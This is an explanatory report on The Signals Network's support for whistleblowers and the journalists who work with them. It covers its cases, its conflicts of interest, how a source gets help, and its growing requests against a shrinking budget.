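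News coverage probably mattered more to Escola Mais, a Brazilian education company that had ignored four requests for comment from Human Rights Watch. The company took steps to protect its students' data within about a day of the April report. Human Rights Watch's *Brazilian Company Moves to Shield Students from Data Surveillance* (2023) noted that it acted after media attention. This is almost certainly the company that TSN says acted within 24 hours under pressure from coverage in 350 outlets. TSN counts the result among the achievements of EdTech Exposed, although that coverage was about the follow-up.

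São Paulo is a counterexample. Human Rights Watch found that an educational website run by its authorities had also sent children's data to advertising companies. The responsible agency did not answer Human Rights Watch and told the press that it was complying with Brazil's data protection law.

The remaining claims come from TSN alone. It says India's government took the rare step of admitting fault and committed to doing better, and that France, Catalonia and Indonesia also made changes. It does not say what those three changed, or when.

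## Supporting a journalist's source today

TSN stopped coordinating groups of newsrooms after 2022 and has never published a reason. Money may have been one reason, since each project took a small staff weeks or months. TSN may also have found it awkward to organize reporters while its lawyers represented their sources. Both explanations are guesses. The MacArthur Foundation, one of TSN's largest funders, still described it in 2023 and 2024 as "helping to coordinate media investigations". The foundation's grant record, *The Signals Network*, omits that phrase from its 2026 entry.

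The Signals Network (TSN) now tells journalists that it does not encourage their sources to give information to additional newsrooms. Under the Big Data Call, every partner received each tip sent by Signal or email. The new policy suits a reporter with an exclusive, who can send a source to TSN without worrying that four competitors will get the story. Fewer people also learn the source's name. But the source loses the protection against interfering owners that Halgand-Mishra once claimed for shared tips. The phrase "does not encourage" presumably leaves TSN's lawyers free to suggest a second newspaper if the first one delays or withholds the story.

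TSN also gets involved earlier. The Global Investigative Journalism Conference's *10 tips for journalists working with whistleblowers* (2019) told reporters that support groups "have no role in the story itself" and that, after finding the source a lawyer, they stand back until publication. Today TSN wants people to make contact as early as possible, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network*, a profile in a directory for AI whistleblowers. TSN helps people who are still deciding whether to speak at all.

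### From first contact to a new job

Either Maria, the engineer in the invented wristband case, or her reporter can approach TSN. The Signals Network (2025) reports that three quarters of the whistleblowers it supported in 2024 were referred by journalists, lawyers, former whistleblowers and other partners. Maria's reporter could also call TSN's staff for general advice about sources with NDAs, presumably without naming her.

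If Maria makes contact herself, she can use Signal or Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, and remain anonymous at first. AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)* advises people to avoid their work email, devices and networks. Maria should send a short timeline, the kind of help she needs and her goal, but no documents. That way she gets advice on the risk of sharing the company's emails before she shares them with anyone.

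Maria is not yet a client of The Signals Network (TSN), which treats her request as "under consideration" until she signs its retainer agreement. TSN promises to keep her name and messages from third parties unless she consents, and to protect sources' identities as far as the law allows. A court can override that promise more easily than attorney-client privilege. Once Maria signs, her questions about the NDA are privileged, but a discussion of safe apartments or television interviews may be confidential but not privileged. AIWI links TSN's offer of privilege to cases centered on the United States, so a source elsewhere should ask which country's rules apply.

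TSN may also turn Maria down. It decides case by case, and warns that no whistleblower "can reasonably rely on the availability of any support services in advance". AIWI lists national security cases and individual labor disputes as a poor fit, although TSN will refer people with such cases to specialist attorneys. AIWI also says that TSN never accepts cases in which somebody gathered the information illegally. This rule might be hard to apply to Maria, because her job allowed her to read the emails, but the company might well argue that she stole the copies.

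If TSN accepts Maria, a lawyer can go through the NDA with her and explain the risks of talking to the press. In the Tech Worker Handbook, TSN warns that reporters have "a different incentive structure than you". Maria should ask how the newspaper will describe her in the article and whether it would fight a subpoena ordering it to reveal her name. She should also ask when the reporter will put the allegations to the company, because the company may start looking for the source that day, possibly weeks before the story appears.

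The Signals Network can find a source a therapist, and specialists to improve their online and physical security. At a November 2025 panel, described in GIJN's *Expert Advice to Keep Your Sources and Whistleblowers Safe*, Halgand-Mishra suggested that reporters ask a distressed source for permission before raising a painful subject, and offer to pause. If a source mentions suicidal thoughts, the reporter should respond directly, call them, refer them to professional help and bring the subject up again the next time they talk.

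Maria may also need money. TSN's Whistleblower Protection Fund gives grants for legal fees, relocation, security, therapy and living expenses, but not long-term ones. AIWI says the application takes one to two days and recommends applying before spending the money. Maria would need a lawyer for the formal application, though not for her first message. AIWI says dozens of whistleblowers benefit every year, which looks too high for 2024, when TSN gave money to 13.

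After publication, TSN can handle Maria's interview requests and help her explain her concerns to the public and look for jobs or fellowships. A whistleblower may need career help for years, and TSN lists difficulty finding long-term work among the main risks of whistleblowing.

### Between the client and the reporter

If speaking looks too risky under the NDA, the right advice to Maria may be to say nothing, even if the reporter who referred her has spent months on the story. The Signals Network accepts this, and its *Impact Report 2025* (2026) describes helping people to "decide whether to act, wait or not proceed at all".

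Whom Maria speaks to first can also matter. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays rewards for information about securities fraud, but Rastello reports that the SEC recently refused an award to a whistleblower who had tipped the media first. If the wristband company had misled its investors as well as its customers, a careful lawyer might tell Maria to file with the SEC before she talked to the reporter. The newspaper could then have to delay the story or lose its exclusive.

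Some of TSN's other work gives it an interest in getting stories published. It offers to help journalists investigate stories, and MacArthur wrote in its 2024 grant description that TSN "pairs" whistleblowers with journalists. In her 2025 conference slides, Halgand-Mishra told reporters that at least one Pulitzer Prize winner or finalist a year had received TSN's support. Clients who decide to stay silent don't add to that record. There is no evidence that TSN has pressed anyone to speak, but 78 of the 79 people it supported in 2025 were anonymous, so outsiders would be unlikely to hear about any such pressure.

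TSN's policy work raises a similar difficulty, because a client who wants to be left alone may also be the best example for a campaign. The Signals Network (2023) advertised "advocacy campaigns built around whistleblower revelations". On its impact page, TSN describes a narrower role, in which it supports whistleblowers as they advocate for change but itself campaigns only for better whistleblower protection. Its recent campaigning mostly fits that description. In *Big numbers. Bigger stakes* (2026), TSN announced that it had joined briefs in two federal appeals courts asking for looser SEC reporting rules. The information request it filed during the Plasma Files fits less well, because it concerned medical machines.

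The Signals Network's *Donors and Financials* lists The New York Times Company among its funders. Another funder in 2025 was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and so has its own interest in what AI whistleblowers disclose. TSN says it will vet the sources of its media sponsors like anyone else's, and it reserves the right to refuse or return a donation that might damage its independence. TSN applies these safeguards to itself, so a client can rely more on the lawyer's professional duty of loyalty, because a lawyer who breaks it can face discipline from outside TSN.

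Outside criticism of The Signals Network (TSN) for working for both reporters and sources is hard to find. Haemonetics and Bicheno attacked the findings of TSN's consortia but did not object to this dual role. Most published comment on TSN's source support comes from its clients, partners and funders, who have little reason to criticize it.

### Daniel Motaung and TIME

Daniel Motaung moderated Facebook content in Kenya for Sama, an outsourcing company. For about $2 an hour he watched videos that included beheadings, and he developed post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety and severe depression. In 2019 he tried to organize more than 100 colleagues to demand better conditions, and lost his job.

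At the end of 2021, TIME reporter Billy Perrigo asked The Signals Network (TSN) to give Motaung legal, psychological and employment support. TIME published his cover story, "Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop", in February 2022. The story also featured a second whistleblower whom TSN had supported. TSN cites Motaung's case in its appeal to media sponsors.

Motaung credits TSN with making this possible, saying he couldn't speak out before because he had "no one in my corner". His account is good evidence, although TSN uses it for fundraising. He was evidently in touch with Perrigo before TSN became involved, so TSN's help probably mattered most in getting him from a first conversation to a published interview under his own name, the stage at which Stark's sources had withdrawn.

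TSN's partner Foxglove represents Motaung in his lawsuit against Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, which he accuses of human trafficking and union busting. A Kenyan court allowed the case to proceed in February 2023, and Facebook appealed. TSN continued to provide psychological support and backed his campaign for changes to the industry, which he took to members of the UK Parliament and a UNESCO conference in Paris.

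### Mark MacGann and the Uber Files

Mark MacGann had far more power than Motaung when he worked for the company he exposed. He was a senior executive at Uber from 2014 to 2016 and ran its public policy work. He later said, "I helped sell a lie." In 2022 he gave more than 124,000 internal documents about Uber's lobbying to The Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), whose project included 42 media partners in 29 countries.

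The Guardian and ICIJ asked TSN to provide MacGann with legal, security and communications support in July 2022, the month they published. TSN therefore had no part in persuading him to come forward. ICIJ already had a large group of newsrooms and wanted TSN's help only for MacGann.

TSN then supported MacGann's advocacy. He told the European Parliament in October 2022 that he favored a proposed EU directive on working conditions for people who get work through apps, and later testified to lawmakers in Belgium, France and the Netherlands. Labor law is not one of TSN's causes, but its help gave one side of that debate a better-prepared witness. TSN can reasonably answer that a whistleblower is entitled to an opinion on what should happen next.

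### Eyes of Iran, March 2026

TSN's part in the third case is much less clear. Forbidden Stories, a nonprofit that continues the work of journalists who have been threatened or killed, coordinated an investigation of Iran's facial recognition system with Le Monde, Der Spiegel, ZDF and three other media partners. They published on March 3, 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and credited TSN as a collaborator.

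In *Eyes of Iran*, Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026) used leaked contracts, internal documents and promotional videos to trace how FindFace, made by the Russian company NtechLab, reached Iran in 2019 and passed through Iranian intermediaries. One license from November 2020 cost 4 billion rials, then about €80,000, and had no time limit. A 2021 contract provided for real-time identification through 200 cameras. An internal document from the Iranian supplier confirmed that both the Revolutionary Guards and the Ministry of Intelligence used the software.

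The evidence that Iran bought the system is therefore strong, but the evidence of how the authorities used it during their deadly suppression of protests in January 2026 is weaker. Nima Fatemi, founder of the cybersecurity nonprofit Kandoo, said he assumed the system was operating then, and the reporters acknowledged that nobody could verify this on the ground. The reporters had asked the organizations named in the story for comment before the bombing began, and none replied.

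The Signals Network's *From Iran surveillance to LA fires* (2026) told supporters that TSN had "worked closely" with Kandoo on the project. Fatemi was also the main named expert interpreting the documents for readers, but the article did not mention that his group had worked with TSN. The contracts don't depend on his opinion, but knowing about the connection would have helped readers.

In the same newsletter, TSN asked for donations to protect sources and "help investigate the stories that matter". It has not said whether it represented a source, obtained the documents or helped to examine the leaked source code. Silence may be the only safe choice if anyone in Iran was involved. But because the published accounts do not explain how the files left the companies, outsiders cannot check how TSN applied its rule against illegally gathered information unless TSN says more.

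### Teaching reporters and warning about chatbots

TSN can advise only some sources itself, so it has also been preparing a free online course for journalists with the Reynolds Journalism Institute, a US journalism center. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Protecting the protectors* set out five subjects:

- secure communication
- sources who underestimate their own risk
- handling documents
- building trust through honesty
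- deciding how and when to publish

Freelancers and community newsrooms, which rarely have a security specialist or a lawyer of their own, were to get priority in the design.

TSN and the institute planned to launch the course in June 2025, but by November TSN was promising it for early 2026. In May 2026, Whistleblowing International Network's *Pre-Register for TSN's Journalist Training* (2026) still described it as "accessible online soon". TSN has meanwhile taught in person, including a session on sensitive sources at the International Journalism Festival in Perugia in April 2026.

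Newsrooms have also been improving how sources first contact them. The University of Cambridge's *Whistleblowing tech based on Cambridge research launched by the Guardian* (2025) announced a confidential, anonymous messaging system that Cambridge researchers developed with the newspaper. The Signals Network lists an article about the system among news of its own work but does not explain what part it played.

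Some sources now consult a chatbot before they contact a reporter or TSN. Rastello reports that several people approached TSN because ChatGPT had recommended it, but Halgand-Mishra warns would-be whistleblowers not to tell chatbots the details of their situation. Maria could safely ask one for a list of support groups, but if she described the emails and her employer, she would be giving her account to another company before a lawyer had advised her.

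TSN has also campaigned for AI workers, supporting the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill, in June 2025. AIWI put technology cases at a third of the about 40 cases TSN handles in a year, while TSN's article for the Reynolds Journalism Institute put them at 48% of its work in 2024.

### How many people TSN can help

Requests have grown much faster than the number of people TSN supports. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from TSN's *289% increase in 2025!* (2025), and those up to November 2025 come from Halgand-Mishra's slides. TSN's *This is a wake up call* (2026) gives the total for the first quarter of 2026. The latest figures come from a development copy of TSN's donation page, *Support whistleblowers*, and may be provisional.

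| Period | Requests | People supported | Supported per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102 | 45 | 44 |
| 2024 | 151 | 40 | 26 |
| 2025, up to the November conference | 443 | 77 | 17 |
| 2025, full year | 556 | 79 | 14 |
| January to March 2026 | 220 | no figure | – |
| January to August 2026 | 497 | 30 | 6 |

The last column is not an acceptance rate, because some people supported in one year may have first written in an earlier year, and TSN does not say how it counts them. It also doesn't define support, so one referral to a therapist might count the same as two years of legal work. Some requests, such as those about ordinary disputes with a manager, were probably never suitable, and recommendations from chatbots may have increased the number of unsuitable requests. The 2026 ratio may rise if TSN was still considering some of the summer's requests.

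Even so, TSN supported only 30 people in the first eight months of 2026, down from 56 in the first six months of 2025, although it received about twice as many requests. It has not explained the fall. Requests may also have slowed. A newsletter listed on The Signals Network's *TSN blog* reports 420 requests in six months, apparently the first half of 2026, since TSN received only 249 in the same months of 2025. If so, it received only 77 in July and August 2026, or about 39 a month, compared with 70 a month before.

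Annual requests to TSN rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2025, but its budget did not grow with them. Intellispect, a company that compiles nonprofits' tax data, lists expenses of $859,600 for the year to June 2023, when TSN had four employees. For the year to June 2026, TSN planned to spend $738,000, which is about 14% less and also below the $1 million on Halgand-Mishra's slides.

The budget allots $580,000 to staff and consultants and $105,000 to the Whistleblower Protection Program. Split equally among 79 people, the program's money would come to about $1,330 each, which would cover some therapy or a few nights in a safe place but not a lawsuit. TSN relies partly on lawyers who work for free, and AIWI says it finds such help for 70% of its clients.

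In April 2025 the fund for direct grants was nearly empty, and TSN considered cutting staff and services before donors responded to an appeal. MacArthur has since promised $600,000 over three years from 2026, which TSN can spend on general operations. The new grant provides $200,000 a year, up from $150,000 under the previous two-year grant.
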